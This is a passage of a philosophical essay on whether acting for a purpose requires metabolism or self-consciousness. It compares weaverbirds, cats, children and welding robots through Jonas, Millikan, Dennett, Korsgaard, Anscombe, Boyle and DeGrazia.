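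The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras objects that this is projection. He argues that we identify life by metabolism, which we can observe from the outside, and then read our own inner life into it, though nothing in metabolism justifies this. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward go further and call Jonas's approach antiscientific because, they say, science has found no purposes in nature.

Hverven and Netland defend Jonas against both charges. They argue that modern science adopted a rule of explaining things without purposes, so the absence of purposes from its explanations does not show that there are none. They also argue that nobody can consistently deny that purposes exist, since a person who argues that there are none is trying to convince someone. At least one species therefore has purposes, and since human beings evolved from other species, it would be surprising if purpose had appeared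 all at once with them. They reply that Barbaras has the order wrong, because Jonas started with the living things we actually meet and treated the purely external description as an abstraction from them, rather than starting with a lifeless process and adding an inner life to it.

The argument from evolution is persuasive for birds and mammals, but not for single cells. Hearing also evolved gradually, yet nobody infers that amoebas can hear even slightly. Some of Jonas's critics think that purposes began with language. That seems much too late, but Jonas needs a further reason to think they began with life. Hverven and Netland themselves see a problem with his judging other creatures' purposiveness largely by how much they resemble us.

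A more promising reason comes from Di Paolo's later work, which Hverven and Netland discuss. He argues that to have concern, an organism must not only produce itself but also be *adaptive*, regulating its dealings with its surroundings according to whether things are going well or badly for it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar as its supplies run low does this, while a candle flame, which also keeps its shape through a flow of matter, does not. This version gives feedback a place in the account after all. The bacterium differs from the seam tracker because its regulation helps to keep it in existence. We can test for that without knowing what, if anything, it is like to be a bacterium.

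It is still not obvious how a weaverbird's nest serves the need to stay alive, since a male can live perfectly well without building one and most of the benefit goes to his chicks. In his review, Di Paolo asks more generally whether sex and care of offspring get their value from metabolism or introduce values of their own, and he finds that Jonas does not answer this. A defender might say that once an animal has appetites, an appetite for building can matter to it whether or not it helps the animal survive. This is plausible, but it relies on the bird's appetites and no longer on its metabolism.

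### Purposes fixed by history

A rival account explains the nest much more easily. The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed in *Functions* (1973) that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product. Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, developed a more elaborate theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984).

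One of Millikan's refinements deals with cases like Christopher Boorse's counterexample to Wright. A scientist notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, yet letting out gas is surely not its function. Millikan's basic kind of function requires a history of copying. Earlier items of the same kind must have done something that helps explain why later copies exist, and the leak has no such ancestors.

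On this account, weaving is for making enclosed, tightly woven nests if past weavers that built such nests raised more young than others and their offspring inherited the tendency. The account also deals well with failure, which was a serious problem for the feedback view. As Millikan observes, most sperm never reach an egg. Their swimming is still for reaching one, because present sperm descend from the few that succeeded. Likewise, a cat can be lying in wait for a mouse that is not there.

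The robot can have a purpose on this account too. Wright allowed that a designer's choice can play the role of natural selection, and Millikan held that tools get functions from what their makers intend. A seam tracker has its arc sensor because engineers wanted something to keep the torch on the seam. If the manufacturer keeps making the sensor because earlier ones worked, the sensor also has a history of being copied. On this account, even the taught-path robot is for welding seams.

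However, having been selected for something is different from having a stake in it. The honeybee's sting is for defending the colony, since colonies with stinging workers did better, but a worker that stings a mammal usually dies. An animal could also have a stake in something without any history of selection. Suppose, adapting a thought experiment of Donald Davidson's, that lightning in a swamp happened to assemble an exact copy of a weaverbird. Since the copy has no ancestors, its wings and beak are not for anything on the historical account. But it will starve if it does not eat, so on the view that a purpose must matter to the one who has it, the copy has a purpose as soon as it starts looking for seeds.

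It may be best to accept both accounts and use them for different questions. Selection history explains what the bird's behaviour is for. Need is a better guide to whether a purpose is the bird's own, because a doorbell can also have a selected function.

### Organisms and machines in recent work

Daniel Nicholson, a philosopher of biology, revived Kant's contrast in *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013). He agrees that machines and organisms are both purposive systems, but he argues that a machine's purpose is extrinsic because the machine serves the ends of its makers or users, who also assemble and repair it. An organism's purpose is intrinsic because its activities serve to maintain its own organisation. He mainly criticises biologists' habit of treating organisms as if they were machines, which he thinks hides this difference.

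López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build on this contrast. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can keep themselves in a stable state or return to one, so stability alone cannot show that something has purposes. The cell differs from the others because it makes the structures that keep it stable, which López-Díaz and Gershenson call constraints. An enzyme, for example, channels a chemical reaction without being used up by it. Every constraint eventually decays, and the cell has to rebuild it in time for the rest to go on working. The gears in a robot arm guide the joint's motion and also wear out, but nothing in the arm makes new ones.

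They distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness and agency, which people tend to lump together. On their account, a system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints, and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. It becomes an agent when it also anticipates and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in view of possible futures. None of this requires the system to think about itself. They also concede that intrinsic purpose is only one mark among several, and that it cannot by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. Kant's watch could not replace its own wheels, but a future machine might be able to replace its own parts.

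Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, draw a firmer line between living things and machines. They argue that a living body is necessary for being a subject at all, and that even a machine that begged people not to unplug it would be only a mimic. They hold that living things, even in dreamless sleep, value their own continuation in a basic way that does not require awareness, which fits well with Jonas. But their main subject is consciousness, and their conclusion depends on a form of idealism in which experience is fundamental and matter is how it appears. Few people who think that birds have purposes and robots don't would want to base that claim on idealism.

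### Dennett's vending machine and survival robot

Daniel Dennett, who developed the intentional stance, attacked the contrast between original and borrowed purposes in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). The paper is mainly about meaning, or what makes an inner state stand for one thing rather than another, but its examples also apply to purpose.

One example is an American vending machine that accepts quarters. When a coin of the right size and weight drops in, the machine enters a state that we can say registers a quarter. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, puts it into the same state. At first we might say that the machine makes a mistake when it accepts a quarter-balboa. But once its new owners have chosen it because it accepts quarter-balboas, that is what it is for, and accepting an American quarter is the mistake. Nothing inside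 the machine has changed. What counts as a mistake depends on how people use the machine, and there may be no exact moment when their use changes its purpose.

Jonas could agree with this so far, since it shows how completely a machine's purpose depends on people. A weaverbird seems different, because if a dealer catches it and sells it to an aviary, it acquires a new use but needs food as much as before. But Dennett aimed to show that our own case is more like the vending machine's than we suppose.

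In his other example, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie in a hibernation capsule until then. It would be safer to put the capsule inside a mobile robot than in a fixed building, where the site might become dangerous or the power supply might fail. The robot will have to find energy, avoid threats and deal with other robots that are after the same resources. Since you will be asleep, it must also work out its own subsidiary goals. It might spend decades on a plan you would never have thought of, or another robot might persuade it to abandon you.

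If a robot can have only its maker's purposes, all of this robot's purposes derive from your wish to survive. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe animals, including human beings, as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. By the same reasoning, our purposes would derive from our genes' "purpose" of getting themselves copied. Dennett concluded that either our purposes are borrowed too, or a goal can derive from something else and still be as real as any goal can be.

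Defenders can reply that genes and natural selection don't want anything, unlike you when you hoped to see the twenty-fifth century, so we can't have borrowed our purposes from them. Borrowed purposes can then be traced back only as far as the first creature to which something matters. Dennett agreed that selection has no mind, but he thought this weakened his opponents' case. If a mindless process can produce creatures with real purposes, it is hard to see why a process that involves engineers couldn't.

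Dennett is right that a robot's goals could be its own even though somebody gave them to it, as is often true of people's goals. But Jonas's best argument depends on whether anything is at stake for the thing pursuing the goals, not on where the goals came from. A defender of Jonas can apply that test to the survival robot. Suppose you die in your capsule after a hundred years and the robot goes on searching for energy. The search no longer has a point if the robot is only an elaborate arm with a battery, but it still does if the robot has to rebuild itself continually out of what it finds.

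### Would a self-maintaining machine be enough?

For Jonas, a robot that drives to a charging point when its battery runs low would not have a purpose of its own, because the current is only fuel. The robot would have to make its own parts from what it took in, and depend on doing so. Di Paolo says in his review that a goal-seeking machine's purposes are derived because they "do not feed back into its constitution". He leaves open whether an artefact could acquire purposes of its own without being a fully metabolising system.

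The American philosopher Jay Rosenberg allowed that computers might one day have interests. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) describes his discussion of ELIZA, an early computer program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. Rosenberg thought that ELIZA's main deficiency was that it could not care. A therapist says things for the patient's benefit, and the program had no interests that its questions could serve. But he said that computers do not have interests *yet*, and suggested that engineers who wanted an intelligent computer would have to build a self-interested one. The legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard similarly holds that a machine must care about its plan to count as a person.

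Paul Ziff, whose view the same essay contrasts with Rosenberg's, thought no robot could meet such a demand. He argued that a robot's behaviour depends on its maker's whim. An engineer could build one that acts exhausted after lifting a feather, or cries out in pain at a caress. So even if a robot cries out when burned, the cry reflects the designer's decision, not the robot's pain. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* draws the same conclusion about purposes, arguing that a robot might respond sensibly to everything around it and still have no interests beyond its designers'.

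Ziff's argument works well against existing welding robots. An engineer could reverse a sign in the seam tracker's program so that it steered away from the seam, and the robot would be no worse off. But the argument is much weaker against a machine that has to maintain itself. Such a machine would not last long if it avoided feathers and ignored fire, so its designer could no longer choose its reactions arbitrarily. Ziff could still say that only living things literally have purposes. The question would then be whether to call such a machine alive, and it is hard to see why the answer should matter much. If the machine produces and repairs itself and regulates its behaviour accordingly, it has everything that Kant's watch lacked.

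### Whether an artefact can have a good of its own

The same dispute comes up in ethics, where philosophers ask whether things can go well or badly *for* a being that feels nothing. Drought is bad for an oak, and not just for people who like oaks. We also say rust is bad for a car, but we usually mean it is bad for the owner.

John Basl and Ronald Sandler challenge this difference in *The good of non-sentient entities* (2013). They argue that if an oak has a good of its own, this must be because it is organised towards ends, which natural selection gave it. They then consider organisms made in a laboratory, which are artefacts. It would be arbitrary to deny that such an organism has a good if a similar wild one does, so selection by a designer must also be able to give something a good of its own. Basl and Sandler accept that ordinary artefacts therefore have a good of their own too, which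 would include welding robots. In later work, Basl uses this result against the view that all living things deserve moral consideration for their own sake. He argues that if an oak's good gives us a reason to protect the oak, a toaster's good should give us a reason to protect the toaster, which hardly anybody believes.

Parisa Moosavi takes the opposite view of artefacts in *Will Intelligent Machines Become Moral Patients?* (2023). She assumes that traditional artefacts have no good of their own, and argues that machine learning, which lets a system improve its own performance, gives us no reason to treat intelligent machines differently. She allows that a machine with a good of its own is possible in principle, but sees no reason to think that better learning brings machines closer to it. A seam tracker that learned from ten thousand welds would lay better seams than one with a fixed program,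 but on Jonas's test it would still have nothing to lose if it welded badly.

Basl and Sandler's conclusion depends heavily on explaining an organism's ends by their history. A philosopher who explains those ends by self-maintenance can agree with Basl and Sandler about the laboratory organism, which feeds and repairs itself whatever its origin, and deny that the robot has a good. But this philosopher can no longer rule out artefacts just because they are artefacts, and has to look at what each one does to maintain itself.

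## The view that acting for a purpose requires reflective self-consciousness

A weaverbird may need its nest, or at least want it, without ever asking itself why it is weaving. Some philosophers hold that acting for a purpose in the full sense requires reflective self-consciousness, and neither the bird nor the welding robot meets this requirement. Most of these philosophers were writing about human action and mentioned animals for contrast. When they discussed animals at any length, they usually made some concession about them.

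### Marx's architect and bee

The best-known comparison of human and animal building is in Karl Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867). Marx admitted that a bee's cells put many architects to shame, but he wrote that even the worst architect "raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality". In his view, the result of human labour exists in the labourer's mind from the start.

Marx attributes a representation of the goal to the architect but not to the bee. Having such a representation doesn't require self-consciousness, since an architect who pictures a staircase is thinking about a staircase and need not be thinking about herself. If biologists found that bees have some inner model of the finished comb, Marx's contrast would no longer hold, yet nobody would conclude that bees reflect on their aims. Some welding software raises a similar problem for the contrast, because it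 calculates the robot's path from a design drawing that is in the computer before the weld exists. Whether the drawing represents anything for the computer is open to debate, but that debate is not about self-consciousness.

Marx added that a workman must keep his will in line with his purpose for the whole job. This takes close attention, and more of it the less he enjoys the work. A bored man who keeps himself at his task seems closer to self-consciousness, but he can concentrate on building a wall without asking whether it is worth building.

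Marx had written about self-consciousness more directly in the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. He thought that an animal does not distinguish itself from its life activity, while a human being makes that activity an object of will and consciousness. He allowed that bees, beavers and ants build nests and dwellings, but said that they make only what they or their young immediately need, whereas people also build when they need nothing. He does not show that having a purpose depends on this difference. A beaver that builds exactly what its young need seems to have built for a purpose. The manuscripts also describe factory workers who are as conscious of what they do as anyone, but whose work belongs to somebody else and who avoid it whenever nothing forces them to do it. So a self-conscious person may still work for a purpose that is not their own.

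### Hampshire and Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

In *Thought and Action* (1959), the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued that it makes no sense to ascribe intentions to a creature that has no means of reflecting on its future behaviour and announcing it. He held that people can say what they are going to do, to others or to themselves, and that animals cannot. He rejected the suggestion that an animal could have an intention but be unable to tell us about it, as a man with a broken jaw might.

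Hampshire's view is easiest to understand if we ask what makes it true that someone has one intention and not another. A woman digging a trench might make the same movements whether she is making foundations or laying a drain, but she can tell us which she is doing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hampshire, Stuart Newton (1914–2004)*, he wanted to leave room for statements about one's own mind that cannot be mistaken, particularly statements of intention. A weaver bird threading a strip of leaf makes no such statement, so we can't use one to settle whether it is building a nest or only fastening a strip.

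However, other facts might settle it, such as whether the bird repairs a damaged wall. Hampshire's argument shows at most that an animal's intentions are less definite than ours, not that it has none.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe agreed that animals cannot express intentions but held that they can have them. As Aucouturier (2021) explains, Anscombe thought that emotions have natural expressions while intentions have only conventional ones, such as saying "I'm going out". She did not regard a cat's stalking as a sign of a separate intention to catch the bird, and wrote that one might as well call a car's stalling an expression of its being about to stop.

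Anscombe observed that if somebody asks why the cat is crouching, we answer that it is stalking that bird and point out that its eye is fixed on it. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020), an essay named after this remark, interprets her as pointing to the wider circumstances in which we talk about intentions. Martin Gustafsson is more specific about these circumstances in a passage in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on animals* (2017). He says we can describe the cat as aiming at the bird because catching birds is good for cats and because cats have the sense organs and other equipment to aim at them. On this reading, the cat's needs play part of the role that Hampshire gave to speech.

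Anscombe's account of human action is more demanding. As Millgram (2026) notes in *The Intention of Intention*, her subject is what we ordinarily call doing something on purpose. She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives her example of a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is pumping water, and asked why he is doing that, he says he is refilling the house's supply. The question does not apply to something he was unaware of doing, so if he never noticed that the pump was squeaking, he wasn't making it squeak on purpose. "For no particular reason" can be a good answer, though Anscombe thought there would be no intentional action if it were the only answer anyone could give.

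The man also knows without observing himself that he is pumping water, whereas a neighbour at the window has to look. Anscombe compared this *practical knowledge* to a shopping list. If the list says butter and the man comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If a detective following him wrote down "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes.

A welding robot's controller contains something rather like Anscombe's shopping list. When the joint is not at the commanded angle, the controller corrects the error by moving the joint rather than changing the command. So practical knowledge must involve more than an inner state that the world has to be made to fit. The man in Anscombe's pumping example can say what the pumping is for, and he could stop if he learned that the tank was full. A playback robot can't describe its movements any further, and it would go on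 welding even if the car had been cancelled.

Eric Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, argues that the cat has practical knowledge too. It slinks rather than scrambles, and keeps out of the bird's line of sight, because it is stalking. Marcus thinks that to act in the light of a fact one has to know it, so the cat must know that it is stalking. The heart's right ventricle, by contrast, has the job of pumping blood to the lungs, but nobody supposes that it knows or intends this. Marcus's conclusion about the cat does not seem to follow, since the cat may keep low because the bird is over there and might see it, which requires knowledge of the bird but not of its own stalking.

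Marcus holds that human beings, unlike animals such as cats, know what they are doing by exercising a power to decide which ends are worth pursuing. A person's intention is therefore partly independent of behaviour. Someone can decide in March to build a house and do nothing about it until June, whereas a cat's intention exists only in what the cat does, even if it is only waiting or struggling against someone holding it. Marcus leaves open which species have this power.

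### Korsgaard and Boyle on acting for reasons

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whose view derives from Kant's, thinks the difference lies in what a creature can do with its impulses. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) begins by separating actions from reactions. The smell of a baking pie may make you salivate and go to the kitchen. Going to the kitchen, unlike salivating, is an action because you take your interest in the pie as a reason for going.

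An animal also responds to things as calling for certain behaviour. To a cat, something small that scurries is something to chase. Korsgaard calls this acting on instinct, and she includes learned responses. A puppy that has met a porcupine, for example, afterwards sees porcupines as things to avoid. The puppy is aware of the porcupine and aware of it as frightening. A person is also aware that she is afraid and inclined to run, so she can ask whether she should. Korsgaard counts this awareness as a form of self-consciousness because the person identifies herself as the one who is afraid.

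*The Activity of Reason* (2009) describes a "reflective distance" that opens between an impulse and the action it would have caused. The impulse can then no longer produce the action by itself. The person has to endorse or reject it, and if she endorses it, she has a reason. On this account, she needs reasons because self-consciousness has interrupted the workings of instinct.

This lets a person give up a pursuit because she judges that it would be wrong, however much she still wants to go on. A cat that wants the bird but fears the dog, by contrast, may stay where it is because the fear is stronger. A person can also assess the end together with the means. The builder may wonder whether a deeper trench would drain better, and also whether she ought to build a house on that meadow at all.

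Matthew Boyle argues in *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012) and *Essentially Rational Animals* that reason does more than assess our impulses. It transforms our other mental powers, so that they differ in kind from those of animals without reason. A hungry commuter's hunger would then come to her from the start as a possible reason to buy a sandwich. *Additive Theories of Rationality* criticises the idea that we can first describe perceiving and desiring as powers that have nothing to do with reason, and then add reason as a further power that monitors and regulates them. On that picture, the commuter has the same hunger as a dog, plus a power that supervises it. Boyle doubts that a bare urge could give this power anything to reason about. He also asks why it should think of the hungry animal as "I" and not as "it".

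If Boyle is right, we can't find out what a weaver bird is doing by imagining a woman building a house and leaving out her reflections. This is perhaps the best support for denying that the bird has a purpose like hers, since much of the temptation to ascribe one comes from how alike the two activities look. But Boyle's claim is about how reason changes the creatures that have it, and it doesn't follow that creatures without reason have no purposes.

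The view also faces a difficulty about how far the transformation extends. Some philosophers who share Boyle's approach call a capacity rational if the question "Why?" applies to some of its exercises, and hold that natural science cannot fully explain rational capacities. Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of ‘Creeping Rationalism’*, points out that the question applies in principle to any intentional action, including walking across a room. These claims together imply that natural science cannot fully explain the capacity to walk, which would be surprising.

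### The argument in steps

None of these philosophers sets out the argument in quite this form, but each accepts a good part of it:

1. To act for an end is to act under an idea of that end as a reason for what one does.
2. To treat something as a reason is to be able to ask whether it really is one.
3. To ask this is to consider oneself as acting, which takes reflective self-consciousness.
4. So only a being with reflective self-consciousness acts for an end.

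If the premises are true, a weaverbird that cannot ask whether a nest is worth building does not treat the nest as a reason, so it is not acting for the sake of the nest, however well it weaves. The argument requires only the ability to ask, so a bricklayer who works for hours without thinking about his reasons still meets this requirement.

Hampshire comes closest to accepting the whole argument. Anscombe links intentional action to reasons, but she thinks cats have intentions, so she would not accept the opening premise for them. Boyle, in a passage Marcus quotes, describes both rational and nonrational animals as agents that pursue goals, but reserves intentional action for rational ones.

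Korsgaard defends the link between questioning one's reasons and self-consciousness, but she also says that animals genuinely act. She describes instinctive action as involving an animal's "taking one thing to count in favor of another". This casts doubt on the claim that whoever treats something as a reason can ask whether it is one, because a cat appears to do something very like treating something as a reason but cannot ask that question. Later, in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she grants that animals learn, make tools and have local traditions, and denies them only the ability to govern themselves by judging their own principles. Whether any other species has that ability is, she thinks, an empirical question.

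### Frankfurt's spider and primitive agency

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt set a much lower standard for acting than for being a person. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs make the same movements because a boy pulls strings tied to them. Only the first spider moves its own legs. Frankfurt thought the same contrast holds between a woman raising her arm and someone else lifting it for her. If so, we cannot explain the contrast by a higher faculty that only people have.

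The philosophy course *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* invites students to question whether spiders really lack intentions. If spiders do have intentions, they are not an example of action without intention. But they still count against the view that acting for a purpose requires reflective self-consciousness, since hardly anybody thinks spiders have that.

Frankfurt did not think that every self-correcting process is an action. Our pupils widen when the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the eye guides the widening, not the person. When an operator pushes a robot's arm through a path, this seems like the boy moving the spider with strings, and when the controller then repeats the path, this seems like the spider moving by itself. But the controller may be only a mechanism like the one in the eye, without belonging to any agent. Frankfurt assumes in his example that a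 spider is an agent, so the example doesn't settle whether a robot is one.

Tyler Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, tried to say what makes something an agent at this level. He counted behaviour as a creature's own when it comes from the coordinated capacities of the whole organism and not just from some part. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, passes this test when it swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. Burge also held that such behaviour can go well or badly by standards that the creature need not understand. A pike that lunges at a minnow and misses has failed, though it had no view about how to lunge. He argued that other philosophers over-intellectualise agency by modelling all of it on deliberate human action. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, likewise finds that philosophers who start from human intentional action have trouble giving a positive account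 of simpler kinds of agency.

Burge's account depends on distinguishing what the whole organism does from what a part of it does, which is sometimes hard. When a cat leaps at a sudden bang, it uses its whole body, but the leap may be as automatic as a knee jerk. The charge of over-intellectualising counts much more against Hampshire than against Korsgaard, who ranks animals on a scale from those that respond almost mechanically to those that may know what they and their fellows find frightening.

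Helen Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, objects to settling what an agent is by choosing a definition. She cites evidence from developmental psychology that infants acquire a basic concept of an agent before they have full concepts of beliefs and desires. If that is right, we each acquire the concept before we have any idea of acting for reasons. But this evidence is about how infants think, and they might apply the concept to things that are not agents.

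Steward also has an argument that doesn't depend on infants. In *Do Animals Have Free Will?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), she defines agents by their *two-way powers*, which are powers to do something or refrain from doing it. Acid has only a one-way power to dissolve zinc, because it cannot refrain. If a cat can pounce or hold back, whether it pounces is up to the cat, and the cat doesn't have to think about its reasons. A simple robot controller with the same settings and readings computes the same torque every time. Steward can therefore distinguish the bird from the robot, which the argument from reasons cannot do, since neither can question its reasons. Her criterion is hard to test, because no experimenter can put a cat in exactly the same situation twice.

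A spider that crosses its web to a fly does more than move its legs. It heads for the place where the fly is struggling and stops when it gets there. A defender of the argument could admit that the spider moves itself and still deny that it acts for an end. Something must then be missing, and saying that it is the ability to reflect would beg the question.

### Small children and reasons that nobody questions

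A two-year-old who wants a biscuit drags a chair to the kitchen counter. When the chair sticks on the rug, she fetches a stool. She is clearly doing this to get the biscuit, but she can't yet ask whether wanting a biscuit is a good reason for climbing on the furniture. One of the argument's premises must therefore be false, because either she acts for an end without acting for a reason, or she acts for a reason that she can't question.

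Korsgaard holds that infants are rational beings whose reason is still undeveloped. She says this about their moral standing, and it may well be what matters there. It is less helpful for explaining what the child is doing with the stool, because an ability the child will have at ten cannot guide her actions at two. A follower of Boyle might say that the child is already learning to give and ask for reasons, so her behaviour is part of a rational life that has begun. Yet if a young chimpanzee of similar skill fetched a box to reach a banana, it would be strange to insist that only the child was acting for a purpose.

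Susan Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that a creature's reasons can be its own even if it has no concept of them. In her view, an animal has reasons if its perceptions and intentions together make certain actions appropriate from its own perspective. She looks for behaviour in which means and ends are separable, as when an animal tries one way of getting something, fails, and tries another. An animal may be able to act on such reasons only in particular settings. For example, a dog might be good at getting through gates but unable to free a tangled lead, even if the two problems are alike.

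The child with the stool has a reason by Hurley's test, and many animals may too. A taught-path robot does not, because its controller has only one way of reducing its error. Requiring that a real reason be open to question would turn the second premise into a ruling on how to use the word "reason". Some animals may be able to question a means or a belief without being able to question an end. There is some evidence that chimpanzees revise their beliefs when the grounds for them turn out to be weak. Korsgaard's builder goes further and questions her end when she asks whether she should be building on the meadow.

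### Absorbed action

A cook busy with a sauce reaches for the salt, turns down the gas and moves a pan without thinking about herself. She does each of these things for a purpose, so acting for a purpose cannot require watching oneself act. The example doesn't count against Anscombe, who denied that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature present at the time. The cook can say why she turned down the gas if we ask, even if she made no comment to herself while doing it.

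But the ability to answer may not be what guides the action. Marcus describes an absent-minded professor who is packing his children's lunches when he gets a message that the school has closed for the day. He starts composing a complaint in his head but goes on packing. Marcus uses the case to explain how someone can hold contradictory beliefs. It also shows that someone can keep acting towards a goal after learning something that removes the reason for it. If we asked the professor why he was making sandwiches, he would stop. Until then he keeps pursuing the old goal, and his ability to reconsider it doesn't affect how he makes them.

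Questioning a reason also may not require thinking about oneself. A man who hears that there will be a frost may wonder whether that is a good enough reason to wrap the garden tap, and he can do so by thinking about frost and pipes, not himself. Some philosophers whom Korsgaard discusses in *The Activity of Reason* hold that we normally reason this way, from what we believe and not from the fact that we believe it. She replies that people can reason about their own commitments, and that philosophers constantly do when they tell each other and themselves that, having accepted one thing, they must accept another. Her reply shows that we can think about ourselves when we reason, but not that we have to.

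Still, the man is deciding what he himself will do about the tap, so he seems to need some awareness of himself as the one who will act. This might be much less than reflective self-consciousness. The American philosopher David DeGrazia thinks that action in general already involves some self-awareness. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, makes the narrower claim that animals which work out new means for themselves are probably self-conscious. He defends this against Kantians, who tie rationality to a conceptual kind of self-consciousness, and against those who think that an animal could be rational without self-consciousness.

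### Reasons and goals

The argument is strongest as an account of acting for reasons in Korsgaard's sense. To endorse a reason, a person must be able to reject it, and she can hardly do either without some understanding that the impulse is hers. This helps to explain why we may blame the woman for building on a meadow full of rare orchids but would not call a weaver bird thoughtless for stripping a palm.

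Korsgaard's argument does not show that pursuing a goal requires the ability to reflect. A weaverbird could adjust its work to reach a particular outcome, and the outcome could matter to it, whether or not it can ask if a nest is worth having. Ruling this out would require showing that a goal pursued without reasons of Korsgaard's kind is not a goal. Hampshire made a similar argument about intentions, which depended on speech. The failure of Korsgaard's argument doesn't show that the robot has a purpose, only that we cannot deny it one simply because it doesn't reflect.

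Defenders of the view sometimes say that only purpose "in the full sense" requires reflective self-consciousness, which lets them grant the bird a purpose of a lesser kind. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, an abstract from Washington University in St. Louis, argues against similar claims about perception that if animals do not perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, they do not perceive at all. One could say the same about aiming. When a cat and its owner both chase a mouse round the kitchen, they seem to be after it in the same sense. Boyle can answer that two activities may belong to one general kind and still differ in form, as a crab's walking and a man's do. But then the cat really is after the mouse, and its owner's ability to ask whether the chase is worth the trouble is a further fact about the owner.

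## The view that acting for a goal already involves some self-awareness

Someone who thinks that purposes require self-awareness can still think that animals have purposes, as long as they accept that animals are self-aware. David DeGrazia has defended animal self-awareness since the 1990s, but he means something much simpler than the ability to question one's reasons. DeGrazia (2009), in *Self-awareness in animals*, attributes it to "most or all sentient animals", meaning animals that can feel, and admits that this suggestion is somewhat radical.

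### DeGrazia's argument

DeGrazia's favourite example is his family's Labrador. Stuck in the study one day, she reared up on her hind legs and tried to turn the doorknob. Kaiser, in *Taking Bodily Self-Awareness in Animals Seriously*, reconstructs the reasoning behind such examples from DeGrazia's writings. The part about action goes roughly like this:

1. An animal that acts intentionally wants something and does what it believes will get it.
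2. Wanting and intending this amounts to a rudimentary plan, which includes a representation of completing the action.
3. An animal can have such a plan only if it has some sense of itself as lasting long enough to carry it out.
4. It also needs a sense of its own body as distinct from everything else and directly under its control.
5. So an animal that acts intentionally has bodily self-awareness and at least a little temporal self-awareness.

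The Labrador only has to take it for granted that she will still be there to go through the door when it opens. She doesn't have to think about her future in general. DeGrazia reasons similarly in *What Animals are Like* that when an animal is afraid, it fears something that might happen to *it*.

He also thinks that conscious animals in general act on desires. He combines this with the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan's claim that agency implies self-consciousness, and concludes that all conscious animals are self-conscious. He accepts that a conscious animal with no self-awareness is conceivable, but he thinks that what we know about evolution and animal behaviour makes it unlikely that any exist.

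Getting food does not always take an intention. DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, imagines a creature that automatically moves towards food whenever it needs food and smells some, and automatically withdraws from anything harmful. It does this without any model of itself in a wider world. By contrast, a dog that wants the bone he left in the garden runs through the house to the dog door, even if this takes him away from the bone at first. To do this, he has to keep track of where he is as well as where the bone is.

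Real frogs may be like the imaginary creature. In a 1973 experiment, researchers surgically rewired a frog's brain so that it reversed left and right when it detected prey, but not when it walked round obstacles. DeGrazia takes this as some evidence that frogs lack a unified awareness of their surroundings and of themselves acting in them. Since a frog hunting a fly still seems to be pursuing a goal, this concession limits his argument to intentional action, which doesn't include everything we might call goal-directed behaviour.

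### Four kinds of self-awareness

DeGrazia objects to treating self-awareness as a single capacity that a creature either has or lacks. Philosophers have often treated it this way to draw a sharp line between human beings and other animals. DeGrazia distinguished three kinds of self-awareness in 2009 and later added narrative identity.

| Kind | What one is aware of | Where DeGrazia finds it |
|---|---|---|
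| Bodily agential | one's body as one's own, directly connected with certain feelings and under one's control | at least reptiles, birds and mammals; possibly some insects |
| Social | one's position in relationships with others | many mammals, perhaps some birds |
| Introspective | one's own mental states, such as being hungry or unsure | monkeys, apes and dolphins, and probably many other animals |
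| Narrative identity | one's life as something like a story, with memories, values and plans | people from the age of three or four; he leaves great apes, whales and dolphins open |

DeGrazia separates these kinds of self-awareness because each is awareness of something different, so an animal may have one without another. A solitary snake can control its body without having any social rank to keep track of. A dog may know where it stands with everyone in the household but have no life story. The evidence for each kind also differs. If an animal recognises its body in a mirror, we learn little about whether it can tell when it is unsure. But the kinds are not completely independent, since DeGrazia thinks an animal can deal deliberately with others in its group only if it is already aware of itself as acting.

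In *Animal Self-Awareness*, DeGrazia also makes the stronger claim that it is incoherent to suppose an animal has a conscious intention but does not recognise it as an intention. If he is right, every animal with such intentions also has some introspective awareness. This seems too demanding, since the two-year-old who fetched a stool to reach the biscuits may have had no idea that she had intentions. DeGrazia says that an intention would be useless to an animal unaware of having it. But the Labrador's intention is useful if it keeps her working at the door, whether or not she knows she has it.

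### Figan's banana

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer also treats purposive behaviour as evidence of self-consciousness, but uses a more elaborate example. The primatologist Jane Goodall saw Figan, a young wild chimpanzee, notice a banana in a tree. Goliath, a higher-ranking male, was resting directly below it. Figan went and sat where he could not see the banana, and came back for it about a quarter of an hour later, once Goliath had left. Goodall thought he had moved away so that his glances would not reveal the banana to Goliath. Singer argues that an animal that can plan to get a banana later, and take care not to reveal its plan, must be aware of itself as a distinct being that exists over time.

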